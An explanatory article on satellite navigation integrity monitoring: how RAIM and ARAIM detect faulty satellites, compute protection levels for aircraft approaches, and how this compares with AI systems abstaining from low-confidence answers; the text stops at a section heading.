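# Satellite navigation integrity monitoring as a model for AI systems that know when to abstain

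## What does it mean to know when a position cannot be trusted?

Satellite navigation integrity monitoring is a set of methods for deciding, while a receiver is in use, whether its computed position is safe to rely on. Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo, usually place a receiver within a few metres of its true position. The crew of an aircraft descending through cloud towards a runway also needs a limit on how wrong the position could be at that moment, and a warning if that limit is too wide for the approach. Aviation receivers compute such limits continuously, and their standards allow a dangerous error without a timely warning in no more than one approach in five million. Artificial intelligence (AI) models present a related difficulty because users often cannot see the errors in their answers. Some systems let the models decline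 to answer.

### How a receiver finds its position

A navigation satellite broadcasts a signal that carries the time of transmission and the data needed to work out where the satellite was at that time. The receiver notes when the signal arrives, and the travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives a distance. With a perfect clock in the receiver, three such distances would fix the three coordinates of its position. Receiver clocks are far from perfect, and one that is off by a microsecond puts about 300 metres of error into every distance. Since this clock error is the same for every satellite, the receiver can treat it as a fourth unknown and solve for it along with the position. Engineers call the raw, clock-distorted distance a pseudorange:

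pseudorange = true distance + (speed of light × receiver clock offset) + remaining error

A receiver needs at least four satellites to solve for four unknowns: its three position coordinates and its clock offset. *WAAS/GPS Terms and Definitions*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the same minimum for a precision approach. A receiver usually has more than four satellites in view, so it calculates the position and clock offset that best fit all the pseudoranges and can use the extra measurements to check whether they are all consistent. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) relies on that check.

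The remaining error has many sources. The textbook chapter *Advanced RAIM* lists small inaccuracies in the satellites' clocks and orbit data, delays in the atmosphere, reflections near the antenna and noise in the receiver, all always present to some degree. It treats faults separately, such as a satellite clock malfunction that causes a large error in one pseudorange.

The receiver cannot work out its current position error from any of this, because it would need to know its true position. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from the point that engineers can measure the error in an experiment with a trusted reference, but the system that has to decide whether to carry on cannot do so in normal operation. It must rely on indirect evidence, such as how well the measurements fit, models of how errors are distributed and assumed probabilities of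 faults. If the models are wrong, a receiver can do every calculation correctly and still produce an error bound that bears little relation to the actual error in flight.

### Accuracy, integrity, continuity and availability

The LPV-200 aircraft approach illustrates the requirements. Satellite navigation guides the descent, both sideways and vertically, to a decision altitude of 200 feet (about 61 metres) above the touchdown point, where the crew must see the runway or climb away. Augmentation systems currently support this approach. The American one, the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), uses ground stations to check the GPS signals and geostationary satellites to broadcast corrections and error estimates. Advanced RAIM (ARAIM), which extends the receiver's own check to several constellations and several faults at once, is intended to support the same approach worldwide with less ground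 equipment. The definitions below apply to both methods.

Accuracy describes the typical error. For LPV-200, the vertical error must stay below 4 metres 95% of the time. Actual performance is much better. The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) found 95% vertical errors between 0.84 metres (Salt Lake City) and 1.69 metres (Miami) at sites in the continental United States from October to December 2025. But a 95% figure puts no limit on the other 5% of errors, so it would be the same whether they were 3 metres or 300 metres.

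Integrity concerns rare, large errors. Pullen and Joerger, in *GNSS Integrity and Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM)*, describe it as the trust that a user can place in the system's outputs. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) adds the ability to give timely warnings to this definition. It explains that accuracy is assessed at the 95% point of the error distribution, while integrity is assessed somewhere between 99.999% and 99.9999999%. It also treats accuracy as a property of the system as a whole and integrity as a real-time criterion for deciding whether to use the system.

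Continuity is the probability that a service, once begun, is not interrupted. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the standards, allows an interruption risk of 8 × 10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds, from all causes. Designers of ARAIM have assumed that false alarms in the aircraft's algorithm may account for half of this risk. An approach lasts about 150 seconds, or ten such intervals, so the full allowance comes to roughly one interrupted approach in 12,500. The permitted risk of an interruption is about 400 times the permitted risk of a dangerous error without a warning.

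Availability is the share of time in which the service can be used. In the same three months of 2025, the FAA recorded LPV-200 availability of 100% at Atlanta and 98.93% at Barrow in Alaska. Solar storms caused most of the disruption in that period. When WAAS detects a disturbance in the upper atmosphere, it raises its error estimates, which can make the approach unavailable even though the aircraft's position may still be accurate.

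These requirements conflict. A receiver that raised the alarm all the time would never mislead anyone, but it would be useless. *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM* (2021) argues that without a limit on false alerts, a designer could improve integrity by issuing them frequently, but the interruptions would make the system impractical or even unsafe. An alarm during an approach forces the crew to abandon it close to the ground.

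### Alert limit, time to alert and integrity risk

The alert limit is the largest position error that an operation can tolerate. For LPV-200 it is 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error exceeding this limit and the warning reaching the user, which is 6 seconds for LPV-200. The EU-U.S. Working Group C ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *Milestone 2 Report* (2015) applies the same deadline to ARAIM, where the algorithm in the aircraft has to meet it without help from the ground.

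Integrity risk combines the two. It is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and no timely warning comes, an event known as hazardously misleading information. For LPV-200 the requirement reads:

P[(vertical error > 35 m or horizontal error > 40 m) and no alert within 6 s] ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach

A receiver can be hundreds of metres out and still meet the integrity requirement if the warning arrives in time. Yan and colleagues use such a case to separate integrity from accuracy. The error grows, the reported uncertainty grows with it, and the system withdraws the position before the deadline. Accuracy is poor, but integrity is maintained because nobody uses a dangerous position without a warning.

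The receiver cannot compare its true position error with the alert limit, so it instead uses the protection level, a bound it computes on its current error that holds except with a stated small probability. An LPV-200 approach may go ahead if the vertical protection level is below 35 metres and the horizontal one is below 40 metres. If either is above its limit, the system is unavailable for LPV-200. According to the Stanford WADGPS Lab's *WAAS Precision Approach Metrics*, an aircraft that has already begun its approach must then fly a missed approach, and the event counts against continuity. The receiver could also compute the integrity risk directly and compare it with the requirement, but *Advanced RAIM* notes that a receiver that outputs a protection level does not need to store the alert limit, which varies by operation.

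Protection levels are much larger than ordinary errors. At the continental US sites where 95% of vertical errors were 1.7 metres or less, the 99th-percentile vertical protection level ranged from about 20 metres at Kansas City to 31 metres at Los Angeles. The gap is this large because the error is allowed to exceed the protection level only very rarely.

Sources quote 10⁻⁷ about as often as 2 × 10⁻⁷. Those that quote 10⁻⁷ are usually considering only the vertical part. The second-phase report of the FAA's GPS Evolutionary Architecture Study, which developed the ARAIM concept, explains that its 10⁻⁷ per approach agrees with the ICAO figure if the 2 × 10⁻⁷ is split evenly between the vertical and horizontal dimensions. The report concentrates on the vertical because the requirement is hardest to meet there. *Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description*, by Blanch, Walter and colleagues, instead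 starts from a total of 10⁻⁷ and gives 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ of it to the vertical, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the horizontal. The vertical allowance is almost the same in both schemes, although the totals differ by a factor of two.

GPS World converts 10⁻⁷ per 150-second approach into roughly one event in 47.5 years of back-to-back approaches. Hundreds or thousands of independent samples are enough to estimate a 95% error bound, according to the magazine, but far too few to estimate a bound at 10⁻⁷.

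### The Stanford diagram

Researchers at Stanford University devised a chart that shows how the true error, the protection level and the alert limit relate. It plots the true error on the horizontal axis and the protection level on the vertical axis, with one point for each moment of operation. At points above the diagonal, the protection level covered the error. Two straight lines mark the alert limit, one on each axis. The following examples use invented numbers for the vertical dimension of LPV-200, with an alert limit of 35 metres, and assume that there is no problem with the horizontal position.

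| Case | True error | Protection level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe use | 2 m | 22 m | The approach continues, and the bound holds |
| Warning that was needed | 41 m | 45 m | The system withdraws a dangerous position |
| Needless warning | 2 m | 45 m | The system withdraws a good position |
| Misleading but harmless | 28 m | 22 m | The bound fails, but the error is tolerable |
| Hazardously misleading | 41 m | 22 m | The approach continues on a dangerous position |

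A pilot cannot distinguish between the three cases with a protection level of 22 metres, or between the two with a protection level of 45 metres. The cases in each group differ in their true error, which becomes known only afterwards, if at all. A warning can therefore be judged needless only in hindsight. With a protection level of 45 metres, the receiver could not rule out a dangerous error at the required probability, so withdrawing the position was the right decision on the available evidence.

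To plot real data on the chart, engineers put the antenna at a surveyed point whose true position they know. The Stanford laboratory did this in the 1990s with a fixed receiver on its campus, and the FAA now does it at several dozen sites. The FAA reports no hazardously misleading event since WAAS became available to the public in August 2000. Its test is stricter than the definition above, because it counts any error that exceeds the protection level for more than 6.2 seconds, even one well inside the alert limit. On the Stanford diagram, such an error might be only misleading. The architecture study defines the term just as strictly, so two sources can report different numbers of hazardous events from the same measurements.

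A chart with no misleading points is weaker evidence than it looks. It plots single moments, so it does not show whether an alarm followed within the time to alert. It also uses the position computed from all the satellites in view, which can mask a satellite whose error is badly understated. Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram*, therefore recomputed the error and protection level for every usable combination of satellites, from four up to all of those in view, or some 17 million combinations for one day of data. On a test signal not meant for safety-critical use, recorded in the Canary Islands on a particularly bad day, the ordinary chart had no misleading points, while the new one had a great many. The operational European signal passed the harsher test at every site they monitored for more than three months.

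Yan and colleagues observe that one hazardous event does not show that a system has broken its requirement, since the requirement allows a small residual risk of such events. A small error at one moment also does not show that the error bound was sound, because the system may have left out a dependence between its sensors and been lucky.

### The same problem in AI

Most AI models return an output for any input. An image classifier trained on a thousand kinds of object will label a photograph of something else as one of them. A language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, selects a fragment and repeats. It does this in the same way whether or not its training data contained the answer, so it can produce a fluent sentence that is false. It can also output "I don't know", but the basic procedure does not ensure that it does so when it should. Developers can attach a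 confidence score to an answer, such as the probability that the model assigned to it or the share of repeated attempts that gave the same answer. Such a score resembles a protection level only superficially, because a score of 0.9 does not by itself mean that nine in ten such answers are correct.

A system can still use the score to decide when to abstain, meaning that the model declines to answer or the system around it withholds the answer, typically because the score fell below a threshold. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 800 of them and gets 40 of those wrong. Its answer rate, the share of questions answered, is 80%. Its selective risk, the error rate among the answered questions, is 40 in 800, or 5%. If the score has any value, raising the threshold will usually lower both numbers, but it will also withhold more correct answers. Papers on selective prediction call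 the answer rate "coverage", but in statistics coverage is the probability that an interval or set contains the true value.

The answer rate corresponds roughly to availability. Selective risk is close to integrity risk but has a different denominator. Integrity risk counts unwarned dangerous errors against all approaches, so the equivalent here would be 40 in 1,000, or 4%. A larger difference is that the 5% was measured on one set of questions, whereas a protection level applies to the position currently in use. That level comes from a physical model of the measurements, redundant satellites, and fault probabilities fixed in advance. Few AI systems have anything comparable. The question is whether one could still bound the error of its own answer, with a stated and very small probability that the bound is wrong, or at least give a warning before someone acts on the answer.

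## How does a receiver notice a faulty satellite?

A satellite can develop a fault and keep broadcasting that it is healthy. On 1 January 2004, at about 18:30 GMT, the clock of GPS satellite PRN 23 began to drift. According to the FAA's *Global Positioning System (GPS) Standard Positioning Service (SPS) Performance Analysis Report* (2004), the error in the measured distance to the satellite grew from 1 metre to 500 metres in 150 seconds, about the length of an aircraft's approach, and passed 5,000 metres within 700 seconds. Two hours later, the satellite's message still marked it as healthy.

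The FAA also computed that day's positions at its monitoring stations with no check for faulty satellites. At Juneau, Alaska, 95% of the horizontal errors were below 3.7 metres, which is ordinary, but the 99.99th percentile was 7.8 kilometres. Whenever the station lost PRN 23's signal or measured it poorly, the calculation left that satellite out and the errors returned to normal.

Most faults are smaller. *An Analysis of Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance for 2023* (Stein, Finn and colleagues, 2025) reports two that year, both clock jumps on the same ageing satellite. One caused an error of about 27 metres in the measured distance for 148 minutes, and the other about 40 metres for 23 minutes. Together they lasted just over one part in 100,000 of the time that GPS satellites were marked healthy, slightly more than the American performance standard allows. Ground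 controllers needed minutes or hours to react, but an LPV-200 landing approach allows only 6 seconds, so the aircraft's receiver has to find the fault in its own measurements.

### Two readings of one position

*Advanced RAIM* introduces the method with a single unknown. Two instruments, A and B, measure the same position along a line. Each has an error that follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reads 0 and B reads 10. The best estimate is the average, 5, but errors of that size would hardly ever leave the readings ten units apart. A test statistic expresses how unusual the gap is:

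t = (B − A) / √2 = 10 / √2 ≈ 7.07

The true position cancels in the subtraction, so the receiver doesn't need it to compute t. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2, so dividing by √2 gives t a standard deviation of 1 when there is no fault. Ordinary errors would produce a value at least this far from zero about 1.5 times in a trillion, so a fault in one of the readings is a much better explanation.

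The statistic does not show which instrument is wrong. It also cannot detect a fault that shifts both readings by the same amount. Suppose the true position is 0 and a shared fault adds 100 to each reading, so A reads 100 and B reads 100.5. The estimate is 100.25, but t is 0.35, which is normal. Equal faults move the estimate by their full size and leave the statistic unchanged. Two AI models can likewise agree on a wrong answer. Every redundancy check therefore depends on an assumption about faults, in this case that A and B are very unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time.

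### False alerts and missed faults

The receiver raises an alert when the statistic passes a threshold, and designers choose the threshold from the permitted rate of false alerts. The designers of ARAIM allowed 4 × 10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds. If each 15-second interval counts as one test, the threshold T for the two instruments must satisfy:

P(|t| > T, given no fault) = 4 × 10⁻⁶, which gives T ≈ 4.61

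A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more faults, because ordinary errors sometimes bring a faulty reading closer to the good one. The table shows this trade-off for a fault that adds 10 to one reading.

| Threshold | False alerts when there is no fault | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 370 tests | 1 in 43,000 |
| 4.61 | 1 in 250,000 tests | 1 in 144 |
| 6 | 1 in 500 million tests | 1 in 7 |

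Only better measurements, or more of them, can improve both columns at once.

When a test statistic exceeds the threshold, the probability that a bad measurement is present depends on how common faults are as well as on the false-alert rate. If one test in 100,000 involves a fault and false alerts are equally frequent, about half of all alerts are false, even if the receiver never misses a fault. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (Li and Waslander, 2019), which adapts RAIM to drones that navigate by camera, incorrectly gives this probability as one minus the false-alert rate.

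### The residual test

With satellites there are four unknowns instead of one. Near a rough starting position, a linear model describes the measurements well:

y = Gx + n + f

The vector y contains the pseudoranges, each minus the value expected at the starting position. The vector x contains the corrections to the four unknowns. Each row of the matrix G depends on the direction to one satellite and determines how much a change in x would alter that satellite's pseudorange. The vector n contains the ordinary errors. The fault vector f has a zero entry for every healthy satellite and can have any value for a faulty one.

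The receiver finds the x that best fits y, giving less weight to noisier satellites. It then works out what each pseudorange would have been at the computed position. The difference between the measured value and this one is the satellite's residual, r. The residual test divides each residual by the standard deviation σ of that satellite's ordinary error, then squares and adds the results:

q² = (r₁/σ₁)² + (r₂/σ₂)² + … + (rₙ/σₙ)²

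If the ordinary errors are normally distributed and no satellite is faulty, q² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 4 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of satellites. This is the distribution of a sum of n − 4 squared, independent, standard normal variables. Four degrees of freedom are lost because the fit adjusts four unknowns to make the residuals small. A fault tends to make q² larger. The threshold is set so that, when there is no fault, q² exceeds it with exactly the permitted false-alert probability.

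The two instruments give the same result in this form. Their residuals are −5 and 5, so q² is 50, and its square root is 7.07.

### The solution separation test

A receiver can also recompute its position without one of the satellites and compare the two results. If that satellite is faulty, the fault affects the full solution but not the reduced one, and the distance between them grows. The receiver repeats this for every satellite, and in ARAIM also for groups of satellites that might fail together. It raises an alert if any of these distances is too large.

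The threshold for a separation that is too large depends on how far apart ordinary errors would put the solutions. *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM* (Joerger and Pervan, 2016) gives the variance of the separation as the variance of the reduced solution minus that of the full one. In the example, the full solution is 5 and the solution without B is 0. The reduced solution is a single reading, with a variance of 1, and the full solution is the average of two, with a variance of 1/2. The separation therefore has a variance of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so a separation of 5 is 7.07 standard deviations, the same value as before.

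The tests differ when there are more measurements. Removing everything in y that a change of position or clock offset could explain leaves n − 4 independent numbers, called the parity vector. The residual test measures the vector's total length. The separation for one satellite measures only how far the vector extends in the direction a fault on that satellite would push it. Joerger and Pervan draw this for three readings of one unknown, where the parity vector has two components. The residual test raises an alert when the vector falls outside a circle, and the separation tests raise one when it falls outside a hexagon.

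Running many tests creates more chances of a false alert, so designers divide the allowance among them. For K tests with equal shares, the threshold for test k is:

Tₖ = σₖ × Q⁻¹(P / 2K)

Here σₖ is the standard deviation of the separation, P is the total false-alert allowance, and Q⁻¹ gives the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with the stated probability. With ten satellites and an allowance of 4 × 10⁻⁶, each threshold is 5.07 standard deviations, compared with 4.61 for a single test. Checking ten satellites instead of one therefore reduces sensitivity only slightly.

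According to *Advanced RAIM*, solution separation gives the lowest integrity risk at any fixed false-alert rate when there is a single fault and the position is computed by least squares. ARAIM's designers based their reference algorithm on it for that reason, and because it is simple and tolerates imperfect error models. Another advantage is that it works in metres of position error, which the alert limit restricts.

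Chang and Ma credit Parkinson and Axelrad with the least-squares residual method and Sturza with the parity method, both published in 1988. That year, Brown and McBurney proposed checking the separation between solutions that each leave out one satellite. Brown showed in 1992 that three of the early schemes were equivalent. According to the EU-U.S. Working Group C ARAIM Technical Subgroup, aircraft have navigated with RAIM since 1993, but only for lateral guidance. In *Solution separation versus residual-based RAIM* (2014), Joerger, Chan and Pervan fully derived the residual and separation tests from common definitions of risk.

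### Why detection takes five satellites and exclusion takes six

A receiver solves for four unknowns, so it can fit any four pseudoranges exactly. Even if one of them is 500 metres wrong, every residual is zero. With a fifth satellite, the pseudoranges may not all fit, so an error can produce nonzero residuals.

Five satellites are still not enough to identify the faulty one. If the receiver leaves out any one of them, the other four fit perfectly, so it gets five possible positions and has no way to choose between them. With six satellites, each group of five still has a spare measurement. If one satellite is faulty, the group without it should pass the test, while the other five groups, which include it, will fail if the fault is large enough to detect.

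With a single unknown, it takes two readings to detect a fault and three to exclude it. Suppose a third instrument, C, reads 0.4 while A still reads 0 and B reads 10. The statistic is 7.07 for A and B, 6.79 for B and C, and 0.28 for A and C. The receiver drops B and reports 0.2, the mean of A and C. Bernath notes in *Fault detection and isolation* that the receiver does not have to identify the bad measurement, as long as it finds a combination that leaves it out.

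In the procedure that Joerger and Pervan describe, the receiver responds to an alert by running new tests on the possible reduced sets of satellites. If none of them passes, the aircraft must break off the operation, which counts against continuity. If at least one passes, the receiver can continue with it, but with some loss of integrity, since it may have excluded the wrong satellite. Suppose A correctly reads 0, while B and C share a fault and read 10 and 10.4. The procedure would drop A and report 10.2, and the remaining readings would agree well. *Advanced RAIM* therefore requires the permitted integrity risk to cover all the exclusions the receiver might make.

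Excluding faulty satellites matters more as the number of satellites grows. Four constellations together put 25 to 35 satellites in view. If each of 30 satellites has a 10⁻⁵ probability of being faulty, at least one will be faulty in about three of every 10,000 approaches. A receiver that made no check before the approach and could detect faults but not exclude them would have to interrupt nearly all of those approaches. Its interruption rate would be almost four times the limit of roughly one in 12,500.

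Five and six satellites are the minimums, and the satellites must also be well spread across the sky. *GPS Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring*, a US report written before the GPS constellation was complete, predicted occasional gaps of a few minutes when poor geometry would leave too little redundancy for a good check. Crews could work out the gaps in advance and avoid relying on RAIM during them, or the receiver could add an outside measurement such as barometric altitude.

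### Faults that leave small residuals

The danger of a fault depends on how far it moves the position compared with how much it moves the test statistic, a ratio that engineers call the slope. Faults of the same size can therefore differ greatly in danger. Suppose A still has a standard deviation of 1 but B is noisier, with a standard deviation of 3. The best estimate now gives A a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1. A fault of 10 in either instrument shifts the statistic by 10/√10, or 3.16, which on average leaves it well below the threshold of 4.61. The fault moves the estimate by 1 if it is in B and by 9 if it is in A.

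The satellite with the worst slope strongly influences the position, but the others can check it only weakly, for example because it is the only one in its part of the sky. Its medium-sized faults are the most dangerous, since small ones do little harm and large ones trigger the alert. In the example, a fault of 14.6 in A moves the estimate by 13.1, yet the check misses it about half the time because the fault shifts the statistic, on average, only to the threshold. The error from a runaway clock like the one in 2004 passes through the dangerous range as it grows, but an error that jumps to a fixed size can stay there for as long as the geometry allows.

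Nobody has seen enough satellite faults to know how their sizes are distributed, so Joerger and Pervan search for the fault that maximises the integrity risk and calculate as if that one had occurred. The protection level must allow for such faults because passing the test does not rule them out.

The check can miss simultaneous faults on several satellites. If the fault vector has the form f = Gd, it has the same effect on the measurements as a change of d in the position and clock offset. The solution moves by d, and every residual stays the same. Any fault consists of a part like this, which no consistency check can detect, and a remainder that affects the residuals. The remainder can be zero when several satellites are faulty, but not when only one is, provided that the other satellites are enough to fix the position.

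Most RAIM algorithms assume at most one faulty satellite at a time, as GPS World points out. Stein and colleagues found no fault that affected two GPS satellites at once in 2023. In April 2014, however, a failure affected most of the satellites in GLONASS, the Russian constellation. *Advanced RAIM* lists corrupted data on the Earth's orientation as another likely cause of simultaneous faults, because all the satellites in a constellation depend on the same data. ARAIM therefore also compares the position calculated from all satellites with one calculated without an entire constellation. This comparison works only if the remaining constellations are sound. In aviation, a fault common to several constellations is considered too unlikely to include, although someone transmitting false signals could deliberately imitate one.

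## How is a protection level calculated?

Some faults move the position by several metres but leave the test statistic below its threshold, so a receiver that passes its consistency test must still work out how large its error could be. ARAIM lists the faults that might be present, bounds the probability that each one causes a large error without an alert, and adds up these bounds. *Advanced RAIM* derives the calculation for one coordinate, such as height.

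### Fault modes and priors

A fault mode is one possible state of the measurements. In mode 0 nothing is faulty, in mode 1 only satellite 1 is faulty, and so on. The modes have to cover every possibility without overlapping, so "satellites 1 and 2 are both faulty" is a mode of its own. Each mode k has a fault prior pₖ, set in advance, which is the probability that mode k is the true state during the approach. A mode doesn't specify the size of the fault, so mode 1 covers a clock error of 3 metres as well as one of 3 kilometres.

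For each mode the receiver computes a reduced solution, which leaves out the suspect measurements. The calculation uses these quantities:

- x is the true value of the coordinate, x̂ is the solution from all measurements, and x̂ₖ is the solution without the suspects of mode k.
- σ₀ is the standard deviation of the error in x̂ when nothing is faulty.
- σₖ is the standard deviation of the error in x̂ₖ. It is larger than σ₀ because x̂ₖ uses fewer measurements.
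- Tₖ is the largest separation between x̂ and x̂ₖ that passes the test.
- Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z.
- PL is the protection level, the unknown in the calculation.

### Why the size of the fault drops out

Suppose that mode k is the true state. The position error then splits into two parts:

x̂ − x = (x̂ − x̂ₖ) + (x̂ₖ − x)

The receiver can compute the separation x̂ − x̂ₖ, which is at most Tₖ in either direction if the test has passed. It cannot compute the reduced solution's error, x̂ₖ − x, but that solution excludes the faulty measurements, so its error comes only from ordinary noise and has the known standard deviation σₖ. The total error can exceed PL while the test passes only if the reduced solution is off by more than PL − Tₖ. The probability of that in one direction is Q((PL − Tₖ)/σₖ).

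The size of the fault does not appear in this expression. The bound covers faults of every size, so engineers do not need to know how large faults tend to be.

The computed height can be too high or too low, but the expression counts errors in only one direction, which Blanch and colleagues prove is enough. A fault that pushes the computed height upwards makes a large downward error less likely than it would be without a fault, so Q(PL/σ₀) bounds the probability in that direction. The fault-free term covers this extra risk because the equation gives mode 0 a probability of 1, slightly more than its true probability.

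Adding the contributions of all the modes and setting the total equal to the permitted risk gives the protection level equation:

2Q(PL/σ₀) + Σ pₖ Q((PL − Tₖ)/σₖ) = permitted risk

The sum runs over all the modes that involve a fault. The left side shrinks as PL grows, so the equation has a single solution. No formula gives it directly, so the algorithm of Blanch and colleagues starts from a lower and an upper limit and repeatedly halves the interval between them until it has found PL to within 5 centimetres.

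### A worked example

Five instruments measure the same height. Each instrument's ordinary error has a standard deviation of 1 metre. Each has a fault prior of 10⁻⁴, and at most one is faulty at a time. The false-alert allowance is 4 × 10⁻⁶ and the permitted risk is 10⁻⁷.

1. The full solution is the mean of five readings, so σ₀ = 1/√5 = 0.447 m.
2. Each reduced solution is the mean of four readings, so σₖ = 1/√4 = 0.5 m.
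3. The variance of the separation is 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05, which makes its standard deviation 0.224 m. With five tests sharing the false-alert allowance, each threshold lies at 4.93 standard deviations, so T = 1.10 m.
4. The equation becomes 2Q(PL/0.447) + 5 × 10⁻⁴ × Q((PL − 1.10)/0.5) = 10⁻⁷.

The solution is PL = 2.87 m. Substituting it back gives (2.87 − 1.10)/0.5 = 3.54 and Q(3.54) = 2 × 10⁻⁴, which multiplied by 5 × 10⁻⁴ is 10⁻⁷. The fault-free term adds only about 10⁻¹⁰, so faults account for almost the entire budget.

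| Assumption about faults | Protection level |
|---|---|
| No instrument can fail | 2.38 m |
| Each instrument has a fault prior of 10⁻⁴ | 2.87 m |
| Each instrument has a fault prior of 10⁻² | 3.41 m |
| Prior of 10⁻⁴ each, and 10⁻⁸ for a common fault of all five | 2.89 m |
| Prior of 10⁻⁴ each, and 10⁻⁶ for a common fault of all five | No finite value |

Making faults a hundred times more likely adds only half a metre to the protection level, because the tail of the normal distribution falls so steeply that a slightly wider bound offsets the larger prior. This works only for faults that the redundancy can reveal. If a common fault shifts all five readings equally, there is no healthy reading left to form a reduced solution. Widening the bound doesn't reduce this risk, so the fault adds its whole prior to the sum. A prior of 10⁻⁸ uses a tenth of the budget and raises the protection level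 by just over a centimetre. A prior of 10⁻⁶ is ten times the budget, so no protection level satisfies the equation.

The result also depends on the assumption that instruments never fail together. If they failed independently, each of the ten possible pairs would have a prior probability of 10⁻⁸ of failing together, for a total of 10⁻⁷. Ignoring pairs would then use up the receiver's whole risk budget. If the receiver also tested the ten solutions that leave out two readings, the protection level would rise by only about 5 centimetres.

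The calculation deliberately overestimates the risk. In the basic example, the most dangerous fault is about 7 metres and moves the mean by 1.4 metres. The probability that the test misses it and the error exceeds 2.87 metres is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, while the equation allows for 2 × 10⁻⁴. Even if every fault were this size, the true risk would be less than a quarter of the permitted risk. *Advanced RAIM* notes that a receiver using least squares could calculate the risk more exactly. However, the exact formula requires the position error and the test statistic to be independent, which is hard to guarantee when the errors are not strictly normal.

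### Faults in one satellite and in a whole constellation

ARAIM classifies satellite faults by whether they occur independently. A narrow fault, such as a runaway clock, affects one satellite and does not change the probability of a fault in another. A wide fault has one cause that affects several satellites in the same constellation. Engineers have to find the root cause of a clock or orbit error before they can classify it, because the error may originate in one satellite or in the ground system that serves the whole constellation.

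*Advanced RAIM* counts two wide faults in GLONASS. One occurred while operators were adjusting the clock reference in steps, which left some satellites on one reference and the rest on another. *Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a GPS case from May and June 2002. For several days, an incorrect term in the upper-atmosphere correction gave single-frequency receivers errors of up to 16 metres on several satellites at once.

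If all of GPS is wrong, a receiver that uses only GPS has nothing left to compare with. Blanch and colleagues use a prior of 10⁻⁵ for a constellation-wide fault in their numerical example, which is a hundred times the total risk permitted for an approach. A receiver that also uses Galileo can compute one position without GPS and another without Galileo, so it can treat each constellation-wide fault as an ordinary mode in the equation. It must also solve for one more unknown, a second clock offset, because each constellation keeps its own time.

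Their example has ten satellites, five in each of two constellations, and a prior fault probability of 10⁻⁴ for each satellite. The receiver monitors 57 fault modes: 10 single satellites, 45 pairs and the 2 constellations. When it leaves out a whole constellation, the remaining five satellites give a much weaker solution, with a vertical error standard deviation of about 2.6 metres. The separation test allows this solution to differ from the all-satellite solution by about 8.3 metres. The vertical protection level is 19.7 metres and the horizontal one is 14.9 metres, both well within the LPV-200 limits. At the same probability, the vertical bound for ordinary errors alone would be 7.8 metres, under a somewhat less cautious error model.

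This version of the equation accounts for small constant biases that measurements can have, for example from imperfections in the signal that a satellite transmits. The receiver has only an upper limit on their size, so it calculates as if they all add up in the worst direction and subtracts their combined effect from the protection level in each term. It uses a conservative error model in the terms that limit the integrity risk and a realistic one to set the thresholds, which affect the rate of false alerts and hence continuity.

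### Charging unmonitored faults to the budget

With 20 satellites and two constellations, there are 22 events that may or may not happen, which gives more than four million combinations. The receiver cannot test them all, so it starts with single events, moves on to pairs, and stops when the total probability of the untested combinations is below a fixed share of the budget.

Blanch and colleagues calculate which faults a receiver must monitor when it uses 20 satellites, each with a prior fault probability of 10⁻⁴. The probability that three or more are faulty at once is at most 1.33 × 10⁻⁹, and the algorithm may leave satellite faults with a total probability of up to 4 × 10⁻⁸ unmonitored. The receiver therefore monitors 20 single satellites and 190 pairs, and ignores larger groups. With 35 satellites and a prior of 5 × 10⁻⁴, it would also have to monitor groups of three.

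The receiver subtracts the probability of the ignored combinations from the permitted risk before it solves the equation. In effect, it treats each one as certain to cause a dangerous error without a warning. It does the same with combinations that it should monitor but cannot, because excluding them would leave too few satellites to calculate a position. A receiver with a poor view of the sky may have many of these, and if their total probability exceeds the permitted risk, it cannot provide a protection level.

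A solution that leaves out an entire constellation is unaffected when several of that constellation's satellites fail independently. To save computing time, the receiver can therefore drop these multi-satellite faults from its list and add their probability to the prior probability of a constellation-wide fault. It still has to monitor pairs of faulty satellites from different constellations.

### The Integrity Support Message

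In ARAIM, the receiver gets an Integrity Support Message from the ground that gives the prior probabilities of satellite and constellation faults, the standard deviation of ordinary clock and orbit errors, and the maximum bias. The receiver needs the fault probabilities from outside because it cannot estimate a rate as low as one failure in 10,000 approaches from a single approach. The receiver itself determines which combinations of faults to monitor.

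In the early designs, air navigation authorities would use the message to adjust what the constellation operators stated about their own satellites. *Advanced RAIM* describes a later plan, at least for horizontal guidance, in which each operator or a body close to it determines the values under ICAO standards. An outsider would find it extremely difficult to predict how a constellation will perform. Gerhard Berz of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL described the arrangement in a September 2026 presentation, also titled *Advanced RAIM*. Each of the four constellations has its own message generator, which analyses data from a worldwide network of ground receivers and updates the values monthly. Until a constellation broadcasts the message, receivers can use default values based on the operators' published commitments.

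The slow pace is the main difference from WAAS, whose ground stations have to warn of a fault within seconds. An ARAIM ground segment only has to estimate how often faults occur, and the aircraft handles each fault. The message is therefore small, and a draft change to the GPS signal specification, *Draft UpRev Partial IS-GPS-200N+003+RFC519* (2024), fits the integrity data into a 236-bit packet, about 30 characters of text. The FAA's *ARAIM Performance Analysis (PAN) Report #14* describes satellite monitoring that supports the GPS message, using measurements dating back to January 2008 for GPS and January 2020 for Galileo.

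### When the test fails

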